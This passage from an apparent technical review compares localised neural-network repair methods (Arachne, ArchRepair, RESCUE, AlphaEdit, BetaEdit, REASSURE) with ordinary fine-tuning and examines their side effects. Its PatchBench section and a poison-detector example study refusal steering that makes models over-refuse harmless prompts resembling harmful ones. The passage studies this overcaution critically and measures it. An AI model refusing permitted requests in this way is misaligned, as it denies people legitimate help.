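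Adding a missing ability by editing weights may therefore depend on someone being able to describe the necessary calculation. Reading Arabic handwriting has no comparably short set of rules, but Hennara and colleagues note that small models learn to read Arabic from gradient training on examples.

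## Does retraining only the implicated part beat ordinary fine-tuning?

Developers can use gradient training to correct a failure from examples, even when nobody knows how to undo it by hand. They can train the whole network or only the part identified by attribution. Several studies have compared these options on errors that arose in ordinary training, and local repair has often worked better. In most of these comparisons, however, the two repairs differed in more than which part of the network was trained.

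### Arachne against retraining

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced Arachne, an early tool for changing a few chosen weights. It starts with some inputs that an image classifier gets wrong and 200 that it gets right. It then scores the weights in the last layer in two ways:

$$\text{gradient loss} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}, \qquad \text{forward impact} = o_i w_{ij}$$

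Here $L$ is the loss on the wrong answers, and $o_i$ is the output of the neuron that weight $w_{ij}$ multiplies. Changing a weight with a high gradient loss could reduce the error, while a weight with a high forward impact contributes a lot to a class's score. Arachne keeps each weight unless another scores higher on both measures, which usually leaves about five weights.

Arachne finds new values for these weights using particle swarm optimisation instead of gradient descent. It tries 100 sets of values at a time and moves them towards the best sets found so far, favouring those that correct wrong answers and preserve right ones. In tests with a single wrong answer to correct, this worked in 20% to 63% of attempts, depending on the dataset. Changing one randomly chosen weight from the same layer never worked, but Arachne had the advantage of being able to change several weights per attempt.

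Sohn and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on the same inputs that Arachne used in this test, the 200 images classified correctly and five examples of a common error. The most common error was labelling cats as dogs in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and labelling shirts as T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The table gives the average number of unseen test images that each repair corrected and the average number that it made the classifier get wrong.

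| Test images | Arachne: corrected | Arachne: broken | Retraining: corrected | Retraining: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all classes | 106.2 | 97.8 | 549.0 | 452.0 |
| CIFAR-10, cats only | 89.8 | 5.7 | 200.1 | 3.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, all classes | 67.0 | 88.8 | 140.8 | 122.1 |

Arachne changed far fewer answers outside the targeted class than retraining did, and the researchers conclude that its repairs are more focused. But much of this apparent precision may come from changing less overall. For every 100 errors it corrected, Arachne broke 92 right answers on CIFAR-10 and 133 on Fashion-MNIST, while retraining broke 82 and 87. Retraining also corrected more than twice as many misclassified cat images.

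The test could have overstated or understated the benefit of retraining. The researchers had stopped the classifiers' original training early to produce enough errors, so retraining could improve them simply by continuing it. But they also call their retraining method "too simplistic", and it had only 205 images to learn from.

*Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), a later version of the work, dealt with some of these problems. It used fully trained classifiers, searched every layer for weights to change, and compared the weights it chose with an equal number chosen at random. On CIFAR-10, Arachne corrected 10.8% of a random sample of errors, compared with 1.7% for random weights. On Fashion-MNIST the results were closer, at 8.7% and 5.4%.

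Sohn and colleagues also compared Arachne with Apricot, a repair method that combines weight adjustments with further training. Across 15 combinations of classifier and error type, Arachne corrected 61.3% of unseen errors of the targeted type and Apricot corrected 10.2%. However, Apricot was designed to raise overall accuracy. They adapted it to target one type of error, but to save time they also cut its further training from 20 passes through the data to five.

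A repair can correct one type of error without teaching the classifier to tell two classes apart. By default, the later version of Arachne gives each wrong answer ten times as much weight as a right one. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on cats by 40 percentage points but lowered accuracy on dogs by 37, because the repair mostly made the classifier more likely to answer "cat".

### From one neuron to the whole network

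Qi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ArchRepair*, first ran a cleaner comparison, using gradient descent for every repair. They retrained a single neuron, a layer, a block of layers or the whole network, each for 100 passes through the same training data. They chose each smaller part by its gradient on 100 misclassified images. The table shows accuracy on test images from CIFAR-10 and the harder Tiny-ImageNet.

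| Classifier and dataset | Before | Neuron | Layer | Block | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 85.18 | 85.16 | 85.19 | 85.73 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 85.17 | 85.23 | 85.24 | 85.24 | 84.80 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 85.31 | 85.39 | 85.41 | 85.47 | 87.43 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 45.15 | 45.23 | 45.23 | 45.30 | 45.52 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 46.26 | 46.17 | 46.24 | 46.27 | 46.41 |
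| ResNet-101, Tiny-ImageNet | 46.14 | 46.14 | 46.15 | 46.22 | 46.55 |

Retraining the whole network gave the best result in five of the six cases. Retraining a block took 52% to 78% of the time but never gained more than 0.19 points. But these classifiers had no particular fault, so there may have been no single part worth repairing.

The full ArchRepair method also adds 1,000 misclassified images to the training data and lets training change the block's structure, for example by replacing a convolution with pooling. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 88.3% for ResNet-18 and 89.6% for ResNet-50. The best of three methods that retrain the whole network reached 87.2% and 87.5%.

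To test their choice of block, Qi and colleagues applied the full method to each of four blocks. In ResNet-18, repairing any of the other three blocks gave only 85.1% to 86.4% on CIFAR-10. In ResNet-50, it gave 82.1% to 87.3%, and two of those repairs left the classifier worse than before. The chosen block also gave the best result in both networks on Tiny-ImageNet. Location clearly mattered for this method, but retraining the block's existing weights had added less than 0.2 points, so most of the gain seems to require more than that.

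### How RESCUE finds and trains an error circuit

RESCUE, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, applies the same idea to language models. The error circuits described earlier come from its search stage. The whole method has five steps:

1. The model answers questions from the training set of GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrects each wrong answer with as few changes as possible. The right answers form a "clean" set.
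2. RESCUE learns a mask, which has an on-off switch for every row of the MLP matrices, while the model's weights stay frozen. It looks for rows to switch off so that the corrected answers become more likely and the clean answers stay likely.
3. The masked model writes four new answers to each failed question, and reinforcement learning adjusts the mask to favour the better ones.
4. RESCUE switches rows back on in groups, and leaves them on if accuracy hardly changes. The rows that are still off make up the error circuit.
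5. RESCUE removes the mask and trains only the rows in the circuit, using the corrected answers.

The loss in step 2 is

$$L_{\text{mask}} = L_{\text{corrected}} + \lambda_{\text{clean}} L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_{\text{keep}} \, \bar{m} + L_{\text{sens}}$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the average mask value, where 1 means on and 0 means off. This term slightly favours switching rows off, and a separate cap limits the number in each matrix. The last term protects rows that the clean answers depend on. Gradient descent can't adjust an on-off switch directly, so RESCUE stores a continuous value for each row. It rounds the value to 0 or 1 when the model runs, then calculates the gradient as if it hadn't rounded.

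Step 3 is useful because the corrected answers are fixed texts. When the model writes its own answer, an early slip can take it in a direction that those texts never cover. Each new answer gets a reward $r_k$ for the right result and for sound reasoning, which another language model judges. RESCUE then compares it with the other answers to the same question:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Each answer's score is $(r - \bar{r})/s$, where $r$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation. If two answers have a reward of 1 and two have a reward of 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the good answers score +1 and the bad ones −1. The mask then changes to make the good answers more likely. RESCUE rejects changes that harm performance on the clean set too much.

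Liu and colleagues tested the method on a mixed collection of GSM8K errors against LoRA and against training the rows found in step 2 without the later refinement. The "other tests" columns give averages over eight tests of other abilities, such as commonsense reasoning.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: GSM8K | Qwen3-8B: other tests | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80% | 66.6% | 73% | 62.4% |
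| LoRA | 88% | 66.8% | 50% | 56.6% |
| Rows from step 2 | 87% | 65.0% | 73% | 60.0% |
| Full RESCUE | 91% | 66.6% | 77% | 61.3% |

RESCUE produced the best GSM8K score for both models. It also raised Qwen's score on the harder MATH-500 from 75% to 78%, while Llama's fell from 48% to 47%. After LoRA, Llama scored 29% on MATH-500.

### What explains RESCUE's lead?

The 27-point gap in Llama is probably a poor measure of what localisation contributes. LoRA made the model 23 points worse at the task it was being trained on, which suggests unsuitable settings. A developer who saw this would try smaller steps or stop earlier. The LoRA settings are only in the accompanying code, so the paper doesn't show how much effort went into choosing them. The three-point lead in Qwen is a more plausible estimate, but it comes from one random seed.

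LoRA and RESCUE were given the same corrected answers, but Liu and colleagues don't describe giving LoRA an equivalent of RESCUE's clean set. RESCUE doesn't train on the clean answers in step 5, but it uses them earlier to avoid rows that right answers depend on. Giving LoRA the clean answers as replay would show whether RESCUE's advantage comes from choosing rows or from having more information about what to preserve.

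RESCUE trains only 1.40% of the eligible rows in Llama-3.1-8B, but that is still about 60 million weights or more, because the model has about 1.05 million eligible rows with at least 4,096 weights each. A rank-16 LoRA on every attention and MLP matrix would train about 42 million. The rows are also spread across the network. In Qwen, circuits for specific kinds of error had 52.6% of their rows in the second half of the layers, close to an even split, though in Llama the share was 65.7%.

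Some of the gain on GSM8K may not come from fixing faulty arithmetic. When Liu and colleagues repaired Qwen with medical questions instead, its GSM8K score still rose from 80% to 86%, and with LoRA it rose to 85%. Both repairs may have taught the model something general, such as how to set out and finish an answer. Llama showed no such improvement. In Llama's mathematics repair, switching the circuit off raised GSM8K from 73% to 76%, and training the rows added only one more point.

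The medical experiment also shows why success on the repair set is weak evidence. It used MedMCQA, a dataset of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and the repair set contained questions the model had answered wrongly.

| | Qwen3-8B: repair set | Qwen3-8B: MedMCQA test | Llama-3.1-8B: repair set | Llama-3.1-8B: MedMCQA test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 3.0% | 59% | 0.0% | 59% |
| LoRA | 65.0% | 60% | 65.5% | 57% |
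| RESCUE | 78.5% | 60% | 81.0% | 59% |

RESCUE corrected about four-fifths of the repair set, but the models hardly improved on medical questions in general. The repair-set score includes the examples used for training. The mixed mathematics set had three training examples for every test example. If the medical sets had the same split, a model could get 75% by memorising the training answers, and about 81% by also guessing among four options on the rest. Memorisation could therefore explain RESCUE's score, and its lead over LoRA on this measure could mean only that it fitted the training examples more closely.

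To show that the choice of rows matters, Liu and colleagues started the mask search from ten random sets of rows for each of four kinds of error, with the same number of rows per matrix. Switching these sets off gave average accuracies of 0% to 13.5%, compared with 90% to 95% for RESCUE's circuits. However, the researchers never trained the random rows, and the earlier results on patching and training suggest that rows that are good to switch off may not be especially good to train.

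The closest available training control is to train the rows from step 2. Training RESCUE's final circuit scored four points higher on GSM8K than training those rows in both models, so the choice of rows may well matter. On Qwen, though, training the step 2 rows worked slightly less well than LoRA, so training only rows found by searching for the fault didn't guarantee an advantage.

RESCUE can also repair errors as developers discover them. Liu and colleagues tested this by repairing five kinds of error in sequence, each time starting from the last repaired model. Average accuracy on the five repair sets rose from 1.8% to 90.8% in Qwen and from 19.6% to 92.6% in Llama, and accuracy on errors already repaired never fell by more than eight points. They didn't test LoRA on the same sequence, and these scores again include training examples.

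### How much depends on the training procedure?

A poor training procedure can make one method look far better than another. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that two small modifications, one of which was to calculate the loss only on the new answer, let fine-tuning match or beat specialised editors when changing many facts at once. Researchers who edit facts in language models had long treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline.

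Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, traced much of the problem to the order of training. Earlier studies trained the model on one fact until it learned it, then moved to the next and never went back. Yang and colleagues went through all 1,000 facts repeatedly, as ordinary fine-tuning does, without changing which weights they trained. They tested several methods, including FT-M, which trains the MLP block in one layer, and AdaLoRA, a form of LoRA that divides its capacity among many weight matrices. The table shows how many of the new facts the models gave correctly.

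| Method and model | One fact at a time | All facts repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M, Llama-3-8B | 75.3% | 99.7% |
| FT-M, Mistral-7B | 41.1% | 100.0% |
| FT-M, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 99.8% |
| AdaLoRA, Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 90.5% |
| AdaLoRA, Mistral-7B | 2.5% | 88.5% |
| AdaLoRA, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4% | 90.6% |

Training a single block in Llama beats AdaLoRA by 71.5 points with the old procedure and by 9.2 points with the new one. Most of the larger lead came from the order of training, though anyone who had seen only the old results could easily have attributed it to the block's location.

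The old order failed because later facts overwrote earlier ones. After FT-M had trained Llama on all 1,000 facts, the model gave 96% of the last fifth correctly but only 51% of the first fifth. Some methods still failed with the new order, one because it trained on only the last token of each answer and another because it restricted the trainable weights too tightly.

The new order also didn't fully protect the model's other abilities. Llama averaged 57.3% on five general tests before editing, 28.3% after FT-M with the old order and 39.3% after FT-M with the new one. Calculating each update from several facts instead of one reduced this damage considerably.

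Yang and colleagues then compared 160 training locations in Llama. In each of its 32 layers, they separately trained the whole layer, the attention part, the MLP block, and each of two matrices within that block. The model learned nearly all the facts at almost every location, much as Hase and colleagues had found when they edited different layers of GPT-J. Location had more effect on rephrased questions, where training early layers gave the best results, and on general abilities, where training a single MLP matrix in a later layer did the least damage.

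Their final method trained the best location from this search, which in Llama was one matrix in layer 22. They tested it on 3,000 facts from Wikipedia that none of the three models had known. The model learned 98.9% of them and answered 73.8% of rephrased questions correctly, while its average on general tests fell from 57.3% to 56.9%. UltraEdit, which learned the most facts of the specialised editors in this test, learned 72.7% and answered 65.4% of the rephrased questions correctly, with a general average of 58.0%.

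This is good evidence that training one small part can work very well, but weaker evidence that it beats retraining everything. The researchers tried training all the weights, and several layers together, but didn't report the scores because the models learned poorly and lost general abilities. Replay or smaller steps might have preserved more of those abilities. The researchers also found the location by training at every candidate and comparing results, so the experiment doesn't show that attribution would have identified it.

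### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

A local repair can be better than ordinary fine-tuning for several reasons, and separating them takes more than one comparison:

| Question | What to train for comparison |
|---|---|
| Did attribution choose a good part? | Random parts with the same number of trainable weights |
| Does it help to confine the change to one part? | The same number of trainable weights spread across the network |
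| Which repair should a developer use? | The whole network, with the settings that suit it best |

A fair comparison gives every method the same corrective examples and the same examples of old behaviour, including any that one method uses only to choose where to train. If the search for a module uses correct answers to avoid damage, ordinary fine-tuning should be able to replay those answers.

Each method needs its own settings, because a step size that suits a single layer may be far too large for a whole network. In Kang and colleagues' tests on rare classes, whole-network retraining worked better with smaller steps. Each method should get the same computing time to try different step sizes and stopping points, judged on examples that are in neither the training set nor the final test. The search for the module should count towards that time. RESCUE made ten passes through its data to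 learn the mask and six more to refine it before it trained any of the model's weights. The method it was compared with could have used that time to try other settings.

Researchers should count trainable weights directly, since a small percentage of rows can still contain tens of millions of them. Asiaee's adapters met this requirement, and placing them at random worked about as well as placing them by patching. Researchers must also train the random parts the same way as the chosen part, because switching them off is a different test. A single random part could be unusually good or bad, so the comparison needs several, preferably of the same type and at similar depths.

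Repairs should be compared when they fix a similar share of unseen cases of the failure. A method that changes very little will usually break very little, and stopping any repair early can make it look safer. In the Arachne test on CIFAR-10, retraining corrected five times as many images as Arachne, so the raw counts of broken answers aren't comparable. A better test would be to stop retraining once it had corrected about 106 images, the number Arachne corrected, and then count how many it had broken.

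## What does a local repair break elsewhere?

Training only one module limits which weights change, but not which behaviours change. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, note that even a single changed weight can affect a network's output everywhere. A local repair can cause collateral damage in four main ways:

1. The module serves several tasks, and a change made for one task affects the others.
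2. Later modules have adapted to the module's error, so they go wrong when the error disappears.
3. The correction also acts on healthy inputs that resemble the failing ones.
4. The side effects of many small repairs add up.

### One module, several tasks

ROME, the fact-editing method, changes one weight matrix that holds many facts. Researchers often treat this matrix as a lookup table. It receives a key, which is a vector representing a subject and a question about it, and returns a value representing the answer. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a simple form of the edit that makes key $k_1$ return a new value $v_1$:

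$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v_1 - Wk_1)\,k_1^{\top}}{k_1^{\top}k_1}$$

Suppose $W$ has a single row, (2, 5). The key (1, 0) returns 2, and the key (0.6, 0.8) returns 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. To make the first key return 7, the edit changes $W$ to (7, 5). This unintentionally raises the second key's output to 8.2. The keys have a dot product of 0.6, so the second output changes by 60% as much as the first. It would have stayed the same only if the keys had been at right angles.

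### Later modules that depend on the error

In the small A, B, C network, suppose B had learned to calculate $h_1 - 2h_2$, which cancels A's sign flip. Repairing A would then turn a correct answer of 3 into −1. Retraining the whole network could adjust A and B together, but a local repair leaves B frozen.

When one model's output is another's input, improving the first model can make the second worse, even after developers retrain the second. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls such an update a self-defeating improvement.

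For example, suppose two detectors check payments for fraud, and a final model receives only their outputs. Of all payments, 60% are honest, 30% use stolen cards and 10% are for fake invoices. The first detector flags all fake invoices and nothing else, so it is right on 70% of payments. The second flags all stolen cards and nothing else, so it is right on 90%. The final model is always right if it reports fraud whenever either detector does.

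Developers then replace the first detector with one that catches stolen cards but misses fake invoices. The detector's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but the final model's falls from 100% to 90%. Retraining the final model can't fix this, because its inputs are now the same for fake invoices and honest payments.

Wu and colleagues divide the later model's avoidable loss into three parts:

$$L - L^{*} = \underbrace{(L_{\text{any}} - L^{*})}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{type}} - L_{\text{any}})}_{\text{unsuitable model}} + \underbrace{(L - L_{\text{type}})}_{\text{imperfect training}}$$

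Here $L$ is the actual loss and $L^{*}$ is the lowest possible loss. $L_{\text{any}}$ is the lowest loss any later model could reach using the earlier model's outputs, and $L_{\text{type}}$ is the lowest loss the chosen type of model could reach using them. Improving the earlier model can increase any of the three terms. The fraud example increases the first. The second increases if, for example, the improved outputs require a curved boundary between two classes but the later model can only draw straight ones. The third increases if the later model now needs more training examples than it has.

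Wu and colleagues tested this on a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras. Its first model estimates disparity, the shift in an object's position between the two images, which is larger for nearby objects. Separate detection models then use these estimates. The researchers changed the first model's training objective, which reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, and retrained the detectors. The table gives average precision in three dimensions (higher is better) for the two detector designs they tried.

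| Detector | Old disparity model | Improved disparity model | Perfect disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

The improved model had a smaller error within 20 metres (1.21 instead of 1.32) but a larger one beyond that (1.20 instead of about 1.1). Most of the cars were far away, so the car detectors received worse information about them.

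The pedestrian result is more surprising because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. The detectors also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier, which probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the improved disparity model helped both designs. It raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.53 to 34.20, still no better than the original system's 34.42.

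Wu and colleagues retrained the whole disparity model with a new objective rather than repairing a specific fault. Asiaee's later patching experiment shows a similar dependence inside a single network. Patching the mathematics specialist's MLP blocks into the base model made it worse unless the specialist's attention heads were patched in too.

### Healthy inputs that resemble failing ones

Suppose a repair is meant to stop a language model from explaining how to make poison. A detector gives each request half a point for the word "poison" and half a point for a harmful purpose, and the model refuses any request that scores above 0.4. The requests that the model should have refused before the repair all score 1. But a question about which poisons are dangerous to cats scores 0.5, so the model refuses that too. If every failing example has both features, the examples can't show that the word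 alone is harmless.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured this kind of damage. They collected 400 harmful requests that eight language models had actually answered, with 50 for each model. For each request, another language model wrote 29 similar prompts, or neighbours:

- Nineteen harmful variants keep the purpose but change the wording, language, punctuation, capital letters or spelling.
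- Five harmless prompts keep the structure of the request but replace its purpose.
- Five harmless prompts reuse its harmful words in an innocent question.

A good repair makes the model refuse the original request and its harmful variants but still answer similar harmless requests. Canesse and colleagues used an automatic classifier to identify refusals. Its labels matched the majority vote of three human judges on 92.6% of 202 sampled responses.

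They tested four repairs that steer the model, adding a vector to its activations as it runs. (They call this activation patching, but it's different from the diagnostic method of that name.) AST adds a fixed refusal vector $r$ to every prompt. CAST adds it only when a score calculated from the activations, $s(h)$, passes a threshold:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha r & \text{if } s(h) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

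AlphaSteer and AdaSteer adjust the strength or direction of steering for each prompt. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with MMLU changes in percentage points.

| Model and repair | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 31.2% | 97.1% | |
| Llama, CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |
| Llama, AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |
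| Llama, AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 |
| Llama, AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 |
| Gemma, none | 18.2% | 98.8% | |
| Gemma, CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.52 |
| Gemma, AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.20 |
| Gemma, AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | −4.00 |
| Gemma, AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.20 |

With CAST, MMLU fell by only 0.07 and 0.52 points, while the share of harmless neighbours that the models answered fell by 26.3 and 22.0 points. MMLU doesn't detect this damage because few of its questions look like requests for weapons or malware, and CAST changes the model's activations only when a question triggers the correction. Even if one question in 500 triggered it and the model got all of those wrong, the score would fall by only 0.2 points.

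Testing only on neighbours would also be misleading. AlphaSteer did little damage on harmless neighbours but lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 10.2 points.

The two kinds of harmless neighbour help show what the correction reacts to. With AlphaSteer, Llama mostly refused prompts that shared the structure of a harmful request and had less trouble with those that contained harmful words. With CAST, Gemma had more trouble with the words. The size of the damage also depends on the prompts. When Canesse and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the neighbours, Llama with CAST answered only 60.6% of the harmless ones, but the ranking of the four methods by their average over the four main models stayed the same.

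None of these methods retrains any weights, so the percentages don't predict what retraining a module would do. But a weight edit can have much the same effect as steering, as it did in the repairs of Qwen3.5-0.8B, and may then affect healthy inputs in the same way. Developers can run the same kind of test on any repair by writing healthy prompts that share one feature with the failing ones.

### Repairs that add up

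Suppose a model's score for the right answer to a question is 1 point higher than its score for the next best answer. If each unrelated repair reduces this lead by 0.01, the model will get the question wrong after about 100 repairs. If the changes are random in direction, they partly cancel, and their total grows roughly with the square root of the number of repairs. A 1-point shift would then typically take about 10,000 repairs.

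RESCUE's five consecutive repairs did little harm to one another, but five are too few to reveal a slow decline. Researchers who edit facts in language models have tested much longer sequences. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that after about 2,000 edits with earlier methods, Llama-3-8B's scores on six general language tasks were approaching zero.

Their own method, AlphaEdit, restricts each edit to directions that existing facts don't use. If $\Delta$ is the proposed change, AlphaEdit applies $\Delta P$ instead, where $P$ is a matrix chosen so that $Pk = 0$ for every protected key $k$. Then

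$$(W + \Delta P)k = Wk$$

and the protected answers stay the same. In the earlier example, protecting the key (0.6, 0.8) means that $W$ can change only in a direction at right angles to it. To make the first key return 7, $W$ has to change from (2, 5) to (7, 1.25). The protected key still returns 5.2.

This protection requires a larger change to $W$, and an unprotected key, (0, 1), now returns 1.25 instead of 5. The ordinary edit would have left that key's output unchanged. If both keys were protected, a matrix with only two columns would have no free direction left for new facts.

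A matrix in a language model has thousands of columns but holds far more facts. AlphaEdit uses 100,000 Wikipedia facts to estimate which directions are in use. In practice these facts use every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit treats the least used directions as free, and each edit still changes the protected facts a little.

Fang and colleagues found almost no loss on the six general tasks after 3,000 edits, but damage to related facts appeared sooner. After 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false edits, Llama's score on similar facts that should not have changed dropped from 89.5% to 67.9%. As with PatchBench, the general tests did not detect the damage to knowledge close to the repair.

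Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these results and continued to 10,000 edits. Between about 5,000 and 10,000 edits, Llama's MMLU score fell from roughly 0.6 to 0.1. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, and it became much worse at deciding which requests to refuse. Two older models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, didn't collapse, though their general scores started lower.

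The success rate of the edits themselves in GPT-J fell from 99.8% after 2,000 edits to 48.3% after 5,000, then rose to 97.8% after 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the recovery was real or a fault in the evaluation. AlphaEdit also worked poorly on Gemma-2-2B, possibly because that model rescales the MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream. The method assumes that a change to the weights reaches the residual stream unaltered.

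Liu, Liu and Li (2026) measured how AlphaEdit's small errors accumulate and developed BetaEdit to limit them. BetaEdit penalises changes to protected facts and regularly adds past edits to the set of directions that new edits must avoid. The table gives the share of CounterFact edits for which the new answer was the model's first choice. MEMIT is an older method that edits many facts at once. All three methods in the table had some protection for past edits.

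| Model and method | After 300 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, MEMIT | 97.0% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, BetaEdit | 98.0% | 90.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
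| GPT-J, BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Suresh and Hariharan, who counted an edit as successful if the new answer was merely more likely than the old one. Liu, Liu and Li also applied edits one at a time instead of in batches of 100, so the same 5,000 facts take 5,000 updates instead of 50, which leaves more chances for errors to build up.

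Protecting past edits helps preserve general abilities as well as the edits. Liu, Liu and Li proved that it reduces the total change to the weights, provided the edits don't work against each other. For example, two changes of length 1 move the weights by 2 if they point in the same direction, but by only 1.41 if they're at right angles. After 10,000 edits with BetaEdit, Llama still scored 57.4 on MMLU, compared with about 60 after the first few hundred edits. But its accuracy on related, unedited facts had fallen from 21.8% to 10.2%.

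The benchmarks also favour these methods because each edit concerns a different subject. When Liu, Liu and Li attached each edit to the last word of the prompt, which is often a common word like "is", the keys overlapped heavily. After 300 edits to Llama, only 54.7% worked, and by 2,000 the model had collapsed. Several corrections about one person could interfere with each other in a similar way.

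Other methods also update the protected directions during editing. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) introduces one for edits in several languages, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) mentions two more, EvoEdit and LOKI.

### Patches that stay in one region

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, limits which inputs a repair can affect, rather than which weights it can change. It works on networks whose only nonlinear step is ReLU, the function $\sigma$ that replaces negative numbers with zero. Inputs that leave the same neurons at zero form a linear region, within which the network is a single linear formula.

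REASSURE leaves the original network alone and adds a small patch network to its output. First it finds the smallest linear correction, $p(x)$, that makes every output in the faulty region acceptable. It then builds a function $g(x)$ that equals 1 inside the region and drops quickly to 0 outside. For a single output, the patch is

$$h(x) = \sigma\big(p(x) + Kg(x) - K\big) - \sigma\big({-p(x)} + Kg(x) - K\big)$$

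where $K$ is at least as large as any value of $p(x)$, ignoring its sign.

Suppose a faulty region covers inputs from 1 to 2 and the output there should be lower by 1. Then $p(x) = -1$ and $K = 1$. Inside the region, $g(x) = 1$ and the patch gives $\sigma(-1) - \sigma(1) = -1$. Farther away, $g(x) = 0$ and the patch gives $\sigma(-2) - \sigma(0) = 0$. If $g$ has a slope of 10, the patch has no effect below 0.9 or above 2.1. Its effect changes gradually from 0.9 to 1 and from 2 to 2.1, which keeps the network's output from jumping.

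Fu and Li proved that this always corrects the faulty region and never changes regions that don't touch it. If $g$ is steep enough, the patch also can't turn a correct neighbouring region into an incorrect one. Later patches can't undo earlier ones, so repairs don't interfere with each other the way factual edits do.

REASSURE corrected all 87 faulty regions in a small network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, and the network's accuracy stayed at about 98%. PRDNN also guarantees its repairs, but it changes the weights of one layer in an expanded version of the network. It corrected all 87 regions too, but accuracy fell to 85.6%.

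However, the guarantee covers only a small area, as a test on handwritten digits shows. The original network classified 98.0% of 10,000 test images correctly. Correcting 50 of its errors with REASSURE raised this to 98.5%, a gain of exactly 50 images, so the patches apparently fixed no other errors. Fine-tuning on the 50 images alone reduced accuracy to 67.0%, but including the original training data, known as replay, raised it to 98.7%. Replay can therefore do slightly better than REASSURE on average, though without a guarantee.

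The patches also make the network larger. In the collision network, each patch added 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches would add about 5,700 to a network that had about 3,000. A patch needs more parameters when the network has more inputs or the region has more boundaries around it.

For a large image classifier, Fu and Li attached the patches to a late layer to keep the calculation manageable. The guarantee then applied to the network's internal features, not to the images. Correcting 50 images lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%. The method doesn't work for standard transformers, because attention isn't piecewise linear.

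### Predicting what will break

When there is no guarantee that a repair will preserve right answers, it may be possible to estimate which ones are at risk. Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues (2023), in *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, tried this with Arachne, which repairs image classifiers by changing a few weights. They made nine repairs, one for each of the three most common errors on each of three datasets, and recorded which test images each repair fixed or broke.

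They then trained simple models to predict these outcomes from four measures of the original classifier's answers: how widely it spread its probabilities across classes, the gap between its top two probabilities, the probability it gave the right class, and its loss. The average ROC-AUC was 0.931 for broken images and 0.768 for fixed ones. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen broken (or fixed) image gets a higher score than one that isn't, so 0.5 is chance.

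The repair was most likely to break correct answers that the classifier had given with low confidence. If it gives a photograph a 51% chance of being a cat and a 49% chance of being a dog, a tiny change can reverse the answer, whereas a small repair is unlikely to change an answer given with 99% confidence. High-confidence errors were also the hardest to fix.

These predictions would be less accurate in practice, because Ishimoto and colleagues tested them on equal numbers of broken and unbroken images. Suppose a repair breaks 1% of 10,000 right answers. At the average rates they report, the models would flag about 91 of the 100 broken images, but also about 1,600 unbroken ones. The researchers also combined images from all nine repairs before splitting them into training and test sets, so the results don't show how well the models would predict the effects of a new repair. The scores could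 still help developers decide which answers to recheck first.

### Repairing without breaking anything

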